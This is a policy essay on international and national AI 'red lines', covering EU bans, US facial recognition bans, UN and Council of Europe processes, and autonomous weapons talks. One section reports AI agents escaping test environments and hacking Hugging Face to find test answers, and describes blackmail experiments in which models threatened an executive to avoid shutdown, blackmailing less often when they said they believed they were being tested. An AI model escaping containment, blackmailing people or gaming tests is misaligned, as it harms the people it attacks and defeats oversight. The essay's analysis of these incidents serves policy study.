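The Danish agency gives two reasons for the ban: AI cannot reliably infer emotions, and trying to do so at work or in education can lead to surveillance and discrimination. The first reason applies everywhere, and the second seems at least as strong at a border, where an officer can refuse someone entry. Several organisations asked the EU to extend the ban to migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need to do so in its first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation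 (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), because it lacked evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people there. Those rules had not yet begun to apply, so the Commission could hardly have had such evidence.

Older laws can sometimes cover uses of AI that a ban misses. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, somewhat under €700,000, after it used AI to analyse customers' emotions in recorded calls. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition would not cover those customers.

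### The enforcement record

The EU's bans were almost unenforced for their first eighteen months. The enforcement rules applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May of that year member states were still appointing authorities, according to the European Commission. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance.

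Denmark moved faster, dividing enforcement among its digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), its data protection authority and its court administration, according to the digital agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections. It included telemarketing, a sensible choice because employers there may use software that analyses employees' voices.

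No authority appears to have announced a fine for a prohibited practice by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. Some companies may have complied by quietly dropping a product, which would not lead to a court case, and others may be breaking the law undetected.

The Commission itself supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers over them took effect only in August, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI alone has thousands of employees. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

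Fines may not work even when authorities impose them. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database by collecting billions of images of faces from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €95 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that European law applies to it and does not appear to have paid. The AI Act now bans this kind of collection, but a new fine would face the same problem.

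The Commission has tried a more promising approach to the ban on sexual images. Many of the apps that "undress" people in photographs come from small developers, who can disappear and return under another name. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how users find these apps, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Pressing Google, Apple and Meta is much easier than chasing many small developers, and it could work even if a developer is abroad. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

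The EU ban on AI nudification apps shows that legislators can add a red line fairly quickly when the harm is obvious. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children. The European Parliament later approved the ban by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The details are less settled, as the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

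The Next Web observed in September that every EU ban concerned how people apply AI, not what a system can do. The December ban comes closer to a limit on capability. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, it covers apps made to produce illegal images and any image model that a company sells without "reasonable safety measures" against them. If a model blocked 999 of every 1,000 attempts and users made 100,000 attempts a day, it would still produce 100 illegal images daily. Someone would have to judge whether its safeguards were reasonable, and supporters of red lines hoped to avoid that kind of judgment.

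### Facial recognition bans in American cities

American cities have more experience than the EU with banning facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco prohibited its police from using it, and the city has kept the ban. In 2024 *The Washington Post* found that officers there had got around the ban by asking neighbouring police forces to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had done the same at least 13 times.

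Other places loosened their rules on police use of facial recognition. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission to use it, but a year later it allowed them to use approved software. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but let detectives use it for violent crimes from 2022, after a rise in murders. It also required police to report each request. *Politico* examined almost a year of these reports and found 19 requests, nearly all concerning Black suspects. Most of the searches failed to identify anyone.

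The reports missed a more important case, in which a private charity in New Orleans ran more than 200 cameras with live facial recognition. The system sent alerts to officers' phones when it recognised someone on its watchlist. *The Washington Post* revealed in 2025 that this had contributed to dozens of arrests over two years, although the city's rules did not allow the police to track people this way. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the article appeared. A ban on police use therefore needs to cover information that others volunteer to the police. The EU's ban covers anyone acting on behalf of the police, but a charity could claim that it acts on its own.

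Studies disagree about the effects of police facial recognition. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues reported in 2022 that American police forces with the technology had larger racial disparities in arrests. In 2024 Johnson and other colleagues linked it to lower rates of murder and other violent crime, without finding greater disparities in arrests for violence. Police forces choose whether to buy the software, so neither study can fully separate its effects from other differences between cities. Neither study measured the effects of a ban. The clearest evidence about the bans is that journalists, rather than regulators, discovered officers evading them.

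### Applying Türk's sentence to real cases

In a speech, Türk called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. The incidents he probably had in mind show what a law would have to specify.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's servers, mostly to find answers to their test, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release.

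The agents escaped their testing environment in the ordinary sense of the word, but OpenAI does not report that the model copied itself to another computer. A law that defined escape as self-copying would therefore not have covered the incident.

An agent first gained forbidden internet access in late May, during training. If that counts as escape, the model crossed the line about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A team at OpenAI noticed the early activity, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed.

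Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company went public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack. OpenAI announced its finding on 21 July. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

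A duty to report would have helped only if it applied early enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI published its announcement within a day of making the connection, so that deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure. A duty to report the first unauthorised internet access would have alerted a regulator in late May or early June. It is also unclear how far the EU's duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

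OpenAI should have stopped the training in May until it understood what had happened. After the attack, it did take strong measures, isolating the model, pausing some training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. But all these measures were voluntary. OpenAI also asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the missed warnings in May.

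Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. These are the right questions, but the Commission asked them months after the incidents.

Anthropic's own cases look similar. In July it disclosed that Claude had left its test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Gizmodo, so Claude also crossed Türk's line. Unless the organisations had noticed the intrusions themselves, they depended on Anthropic to tell them. Anthropic should have told them at once, along with a regulator who could check whether other organisations were affected.

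If crossing the red line automatically made a model illegal, governments would have had to ban models from two leading American developers in the same month, and they would probably have looked for a reason not to. A rule would be easier to enforce if it first required the developer to stop, report and fix the problem, and banned the model only if the fix failed.

In blackmail experiments in 2025, Anthropic gave 16 leading models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no case of a model doing this in real use.

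Read literally, Türk's sentence sets a line that nobody crossed, because the victim was fictional and was a customer of the AI developer, not a developer himself. If staged behaviour and victims who weren't developers counted, most of the best models of 2025 would have been "too powerful", including some much weaker than today's.

One advantage of these experiments as evidence is that anyone with access to the models could repeat them, because Anthropic published its code. An escape inside a company, by contrast, may be visible only to that company. The appropriate response to the blackmail results was for every developer to retrain its models, test them again in new scenarios and publish the findings.

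### Limits on what an AI can do

A test can exaggerate a danger, because behaviour in a staged scenario may not occur in real use. It can also underestimate one, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In another version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the trials where it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said it was being tested.

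Safeguards also change test results. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The law should specify the test conditions and treat a bad result as a reason for closer inspection. A real break-in should require an immediate stop, even if it happens during a test, as it did in July.

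Capability also comes in degrees and depends on effort. A model with a 2% chance of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt seems fairly harmless after one attempt, but over 100 attempts its chance of at least one success is 87%. The agents that drove the July incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. A limit on hacking ability would therefore have to state how many attempts and how much computing power the tester may use.

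Any limit on an AI system's test scores would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the alcohol limit for drivers. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, but the limit works because police can measure it and drivers know it in advance. Scientists know much less about how test scores relate to catastrophes than about how alcohol relates to crashes, so the comparison is weaker for AI. Regulators could allow for this uncertainty by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous.

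A system's purpose is no easier to use as a test. According to the European Commission, one EU government suggested banning AI systems "intended to develop or distribute malware" that could do serious damage. In May 2026, the Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk. The proposed ban would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later, because nobody intended them to do so.

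Computing power is easier to measure than either, which is why the EU uses 10²⁵ training operations as a sign that a model may be dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below the threshold. Extra reasoning after training, which the threshold doesn't count, can raise a model's abilities further.

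A threshold can still help decide which models to examine, as long as somebody updates it. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Only new legislation can change the list of prohibited practices, which protects the bans from a Commission that might want to weaken them but also delays additions.

Security exceptions are the hardest problem politically. The AI Act exempts national security and has separate exceptions for the police. A limit on dangerous behaviour would also need an exception, because companies have to test whether a model can hack in order to protect people from it. The July incident happened during this kind of testing, so a general exemption for security research would have excused it.

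The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by attaching conditions to the exception. Each country may keep up to a tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for medicine, research and protection, but it must declare them to inspectors. An AI law could likewise let a company test dangerous abilities only on a sealed network that an outsider has checked, with monitors running and a duty to report any escape. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

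## Whether the states that host AI developers will agree

Even a carefully drafted ban binds only the governments that accept it and, through them, the companies they regulate. The United States and China, the main host states, have both accepted nonbinding international texts on AI, but neither has accepted a binding international limit on what its developers may build.

The states that host AI developers are almost certainly aware of the subject. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

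### The Human Rights Council's autumn session

Türk called for red lines on the opening day of the Council's 63rd session. Countries were already bringing competing proposals on AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A month later the Council adopted resolution 63/15 on AI.

Egypt and Bangladesh led the group behind the resolution, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reports. Egypt wanted developing countries to share in the benefits of AI, so the resolution stresses the right to development, decent work, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. Its practical steps are a Council meeting on AI, human rights and the technology gap, and a report on that meeting.

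The resolution overlaps with Türk's requests. Yuval Shany notes in his summary for the Institute for Ethics in AI that it calls for human rights due diligence, impact assessments and effective remedies. Three weeks earlier, Türk had asked host states to make due diligence compulsory, but the Council can only encourage them to do so.

In a joint assessment of the session published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), civil society groups welcomed the attention to economic and social rights and to the environment, but regretted that the resolution does too little about AI surveillance and about freedom of assembly and association. The resolution may be weak on these points because several Council members closely monitor protesters in their own countries.

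China brought a resolution, on behalf of 47 countries, about making public life accessible to everyone. It asks countries to develop emerging technologies such as AI in an inclusive, fair and secure way, according to Xinhua's *Consejo de Derechos Humanos de la ONU adopta resolución propuesta por China* (2026). Switzerland led two resolutions on transitional justice, which deals with the aftermath of war and dictatorship. The Swiss government thinks AI could make a major difference in that field, according to a summary in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026).

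The Council adopted both the AI resolution and the Chinese one without a vote, so their adoption shows very little about whether the host states agree. The United States was not a member. It withdrew from the Council's work in 2025, and the civil society groups name it alongside Nicaragua for refusing to take part in the Council's regular reviews of each country. China was a member, but a state can let a resolution pass and still reject it. *UN Adopts AI Transparency Resolution Co-Presented by Morocco* (Ntungwabona, 2023) reports that China and India dissociated themselves from an AI resolution the Council adopted by consensus in 2023.

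### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity and assess the evidence. Its role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss what to do about AI.

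Neither body can prohibit anything. The Assembly also left military AI out of their work, which excludes two of the most popular red lines, those on autonomous weapons and nuclear launches. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* criticises this gap and another on surveillance.

Even so, the United States opposed the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

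In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel found that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. This supports taking precautions, but it isn't enough to determine which model governments should prohibit or at what point.

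Maria Ressa, the other chair, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Bengio signed it. A government that already distrusts the panel could easily portray it as part of a campaign, although the chairs' views don't make the panel's science wrong and 38 other experts share responsibility for that science. The full report, due in 2027, will be more persuasive if members who oppose a treaty agree with its findings.

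Climate change offers a precedent for turning a scientific assessment into law. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a framework treaty two years later. That treaty set no binding limits on emissions, so governments added them in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and produced a co-chairs' summary that commits no government to anything. At the meeting, China defended every country's right to choose its AI products. The United States has since warned against letting dialogue drift towards global governance.

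States disagree even about the dialogue, as a vote in November showed. Russia asked the General Assembly's economic committee to endorse the first year of both bodies and to affirm the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. The committee approved Russia's draft by 79 votes to 57. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI counts 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, the same number it reports for a trade vote that day. RAPSI expected the full Assembly to consider the draft in December.

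The 57 opponents included supporters of regulation such as the EU, which has the world's strictest AI law. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the two bodies' mandates. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

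States are unlikely to agree soon on inspections when they can't agree on how to endorse a discussion, but they can still agree on narrower matters. The same month, after weeks of negotiation, UN members adopted a Norwegian resolution on protecting human rights defenders in the digital age, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026).

António Guterres, who has pressed for AI guardrails for much of his decade as Secretary-General, is also leaving. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical. A new Secretary-General can influence whether AI stays on the agenda, but has no more power than Guterres to make a host state sign.

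### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which developed the HUDERIA assessment method, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Non-member states can join, and eleven took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but not China.

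A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their existence. Its laws must provide for oversight, equality, privacy and accountability. It must also assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain about serious violations, and ensure that they are told, where appropriate, when they are dealing with an AI system.

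The convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that that party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it prohibits no particular use. A government that wants to score its citizens could decide that scoring is compatible and go ahead. The duty to consider red lines is useful mainly where a parliament, a court or the press can challenge the government's answer.

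The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise after the United States pressed for a treaty that covered only the public sector unless a state decided otherwise. Two parties could therefore treat the same developer very differently and both comply.

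States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much these clauses matter. If the United States had ratified the convention, the exception for risky testing could have brought the incident within the treaty even though OpenAI's model was still in research, because the agents obtained private data from Hugging Face. The consequences would then have depended on which measures the United States had chosen for private companies. If it had chosen voluntary guidelines, another party to the convention could have argued that they were inadequate, but the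 convention gives no international inspector or court the power to make OpenAI do anything.

Parties to the new treaty supervise each other through periodic reports and a conference. This is weaker than supervision under the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals take a government to court. Most European parties will be subject to both treaties, so accountability will be weakest for parties that the European Convention doesn't cover.

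Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. At the start of 2026 it still had too few ratifications. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, and ratification would need the Senate's approval and a president who supported it.

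### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

A ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves has been under negotiation longer than any other proposed AI red line. The idea came partly from the UN's human rights system. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the Human Rights Council's expert on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The following year diplomats began discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. A formal group of government experts has worked on the issue since 2017.

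Many states now support a two-part approach. A treaty would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, such as ones whose effects the operator can't predict or control. It would regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and where and how long they may operate, and by requiring human supervision. A warship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, for example, but its crew might have to switch it off near civilian aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, which is closer to what Türk wants.

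Sceptics have a point when they say the ban would add little because the laws of war already forbid weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The rules for other weapons would add more, since existing law doesn't specifically limit how large an area an autonomous drone may search or how long it may search without new orders.

A state can support a red line without giving up much. In 2018 China announced that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons with several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and a ban on those terms would have left out nearly every weapon that worries campaigners.

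Procedure has been as much of an obstacle as definitions. The group decides by consensus, so any one of about 130 parties can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 27%. Real governments influence each other, and diplomats can often talk a small state out of an objection, but they can't do that with Russia or the United States. At the 2021 review conference, both opposed opening treaty negotiations, which many other parties favoured.

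Campaigners therefore turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in 2024 by 166 to 3. These resolutions led to reports and consultations but could not ban the weapons. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, while China abstained. In November 2025, however, the United States joined Russia and three other states in voting against a new resolution, which 156 states supported in committee.

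In 2023 Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. By September 2025, 42 states considered the expert group's draft good enough to begin negotiations. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, where states again needed consensus to decide what to do with its work. At most, the conference could have started negotiations on a treaty. More than twelve years after the first meeting, no binding international rule specifically limits autonomous weapons.

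In 1995, states in the same convention agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined. But the ban was narrow, and armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful for almost everything an army does. The war in Ukraine has made it more useful, because a drone that can steer itself keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio link.

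General-purpose AI seems more like autonomy in weapons than like blinding lasers. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might resemble the laser ban, since no government is known to want an AI system that can launch them. A limit on how capable a model may become would require states to give up something they value highly and expect to become more valuable.

### China's position and its contacts with Washington

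China's official position sounds much more favourable to global rules than America's. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have a voice. It supports a central role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials also treat loss of control as a real danger and included it in a national AI safety framework in September 2025.

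China has also required companies, since 2023, to pass a security assessment before offering certain chatbots to the public. But the same rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so part of the assessment is censorship. Türk wants the United States and China to align their regulations. From a human rights point of view, they should align their tests for dangerous abilities and leave out the political tests.

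China has given less sign that it would accept limits on its frontier models or let foreign inspectors check them. It admits inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear weapons, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. It could make a similar argument about AI. If both sides agreed to slow down while the United States kept its restrictions on chip exports, China might conclude that the agreement would preserve the American lead. Dario Amodei's proposal to combine coordination with export controls has this weakness.

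The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement on nuclear launches that November. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. Both did endorse the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi that month, which relied on voluntary cooperation.

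Their agreement in 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents is more practical. Hotlines have sometimes come before real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union created theirs in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Neither the hotline nor the 1971 promise required them to trust each other's intentions, since both countries wanted to avoid starting a war by mistake.

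A hotline is only useful if somebody knows what to report and the other side answers. OpenAI didn't discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, so before then it had nothing to report that Washington could have passed on to Beijing. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two sides would have to agree in advance which incidents require a call and how soon. A deadline of a few hours would force each government to demand prompt reports from its own companies, which Türk asked for.

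### Four routes to a binding limit

Supporters of red lines often speak of a treaty as if there were only one kind. States could create a binding limit in several ways, and the choice determines whom it would bind:

| Route | Who would be bound | Who would be left out |
|---|---|---|
| A universal treaty | Every state that ratifies it, and companies through those states' laws | Any state that refuses, at present very probably the United States |
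| A treaty among willing states | Its members, and foreign companies that sell in their markets | Probably both host states, and models that developers there use only internally |
| Matching national laws | Companies in each country that passes the law | Developers elsewhere, and armies and intelligence agencies if the laws exempt them |
| An agreement between the United States and China | Both governments, and most frontier developers | Nearly four fifths of the world's people, and developers in other countries |

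#### A universal treaty

A treaty open to all states is arguably the fairest option, because all of them could help write it. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, which avoids the veto that has held up the weapons talks, but it can't make any state ratify the result. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

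Drafters could try to protect the members by keeping the treaty from taking effect until the important states have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states ratify. Nine have not, including the United States and China, so after thirty years it is still not in force. Requiring both host states to ratify an AI treaty before it takes effect would likewise let either one block it.

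A threshold based on computing power would be more flexible. The treaty would take effect once its members held a set share of the world's AI computing capacity. Suppose the United States had 70%, China 15% and all other states 15%. Any threshold above 30% would require the United States to join, and any above 85% would require China as well. The United States would probably reject a threshold of 60%, because the treaty could then bind its companies but not China's.

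#### A treaty among willing states

A smaller group could move much faster. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines in October 1996, after talks under the same consensus rule had disappointed supporters of a ban. The treaty was ready for signature 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the United States at times followed much of the ban. By early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

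The agreement of the host states matters more for some red lines than for others. If 60 countries banned social scoring by their own governments, the ban would protect their residents even if China ignored it. But a limit on self-replicating models would protect nobody if an American or Chinese developer could still build one that spread across the internet.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could put similar pressure on outsiders by refusing to buy models from developers that broke its limits. This would work best on companies that need the European market, and would have the least effect on models that developers use only internally.

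Control over chips offers more leverage, but it's hard to use. Taiwan, the main manufacturer, can't join a UN treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. It also depends on the United States for weapons. The Dutch machines that print the chips contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against an embargo. A coalition of suppliers could hardly coerce a host state, though it might persuade one that was undecided.

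#### Matching national laws

Host states could pass similar laws without signing anything. Banking regulation works roughly this way. In 1988 a committee of central banks in Basel agreed on how much capital banks should hold. The agreement was not legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote its rules into their own regulations. But governments have delayed or softened later versions when their banks complained.

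This route suits incident reporting and model testing, which each country can introduce on its own. It also lets the United States regulate its companies without accepting the international authority that Trump rejects. American and Chinese lawmakers could make some limits conditional, so that a cap on self-improvement applied only while the other country enforced an equivalent one. Each country would then need a way to judge whether the other's cap was equivalent and whether companies obeyed it.

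Even friendly governments don't regulate the same models. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ training operations, while California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. A model between the two thresholds may face strict duties in the EU and none under the Californian law. Differences this large would give China and the United States much to dispute. The EU and California could also each repeal their law without breaking a promise to the other.

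#### An agreement between the host states

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier developers, and two delegations can compromise more easily than 190. The two states could start with a goal both already say they share, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and add limits on models only when they could verify compliance.

Leaving other states out could eventually damage the agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, mainly because the United States accused Russia of breaking it, but American officials also complained that it left China free to build such missiles. An AI agreement would face the same complaint as soon as a company in France or the Gulf caught up.

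Other countries would also have no way to impose limits that neither host state wants. The United States and China might restrict models that could escape their control while leaving mass surveillance unrestricted. That would address much of what alarmed Türk in September, but very little of what his office has worked on since 2021.

Other states could later join an agreement between the two. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Other governments then negotiated changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and now has about 190 parties. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have never kept that promise, so countries joining an American and Chinese draft on AI would be wise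 to ask for obligations with deadlines.
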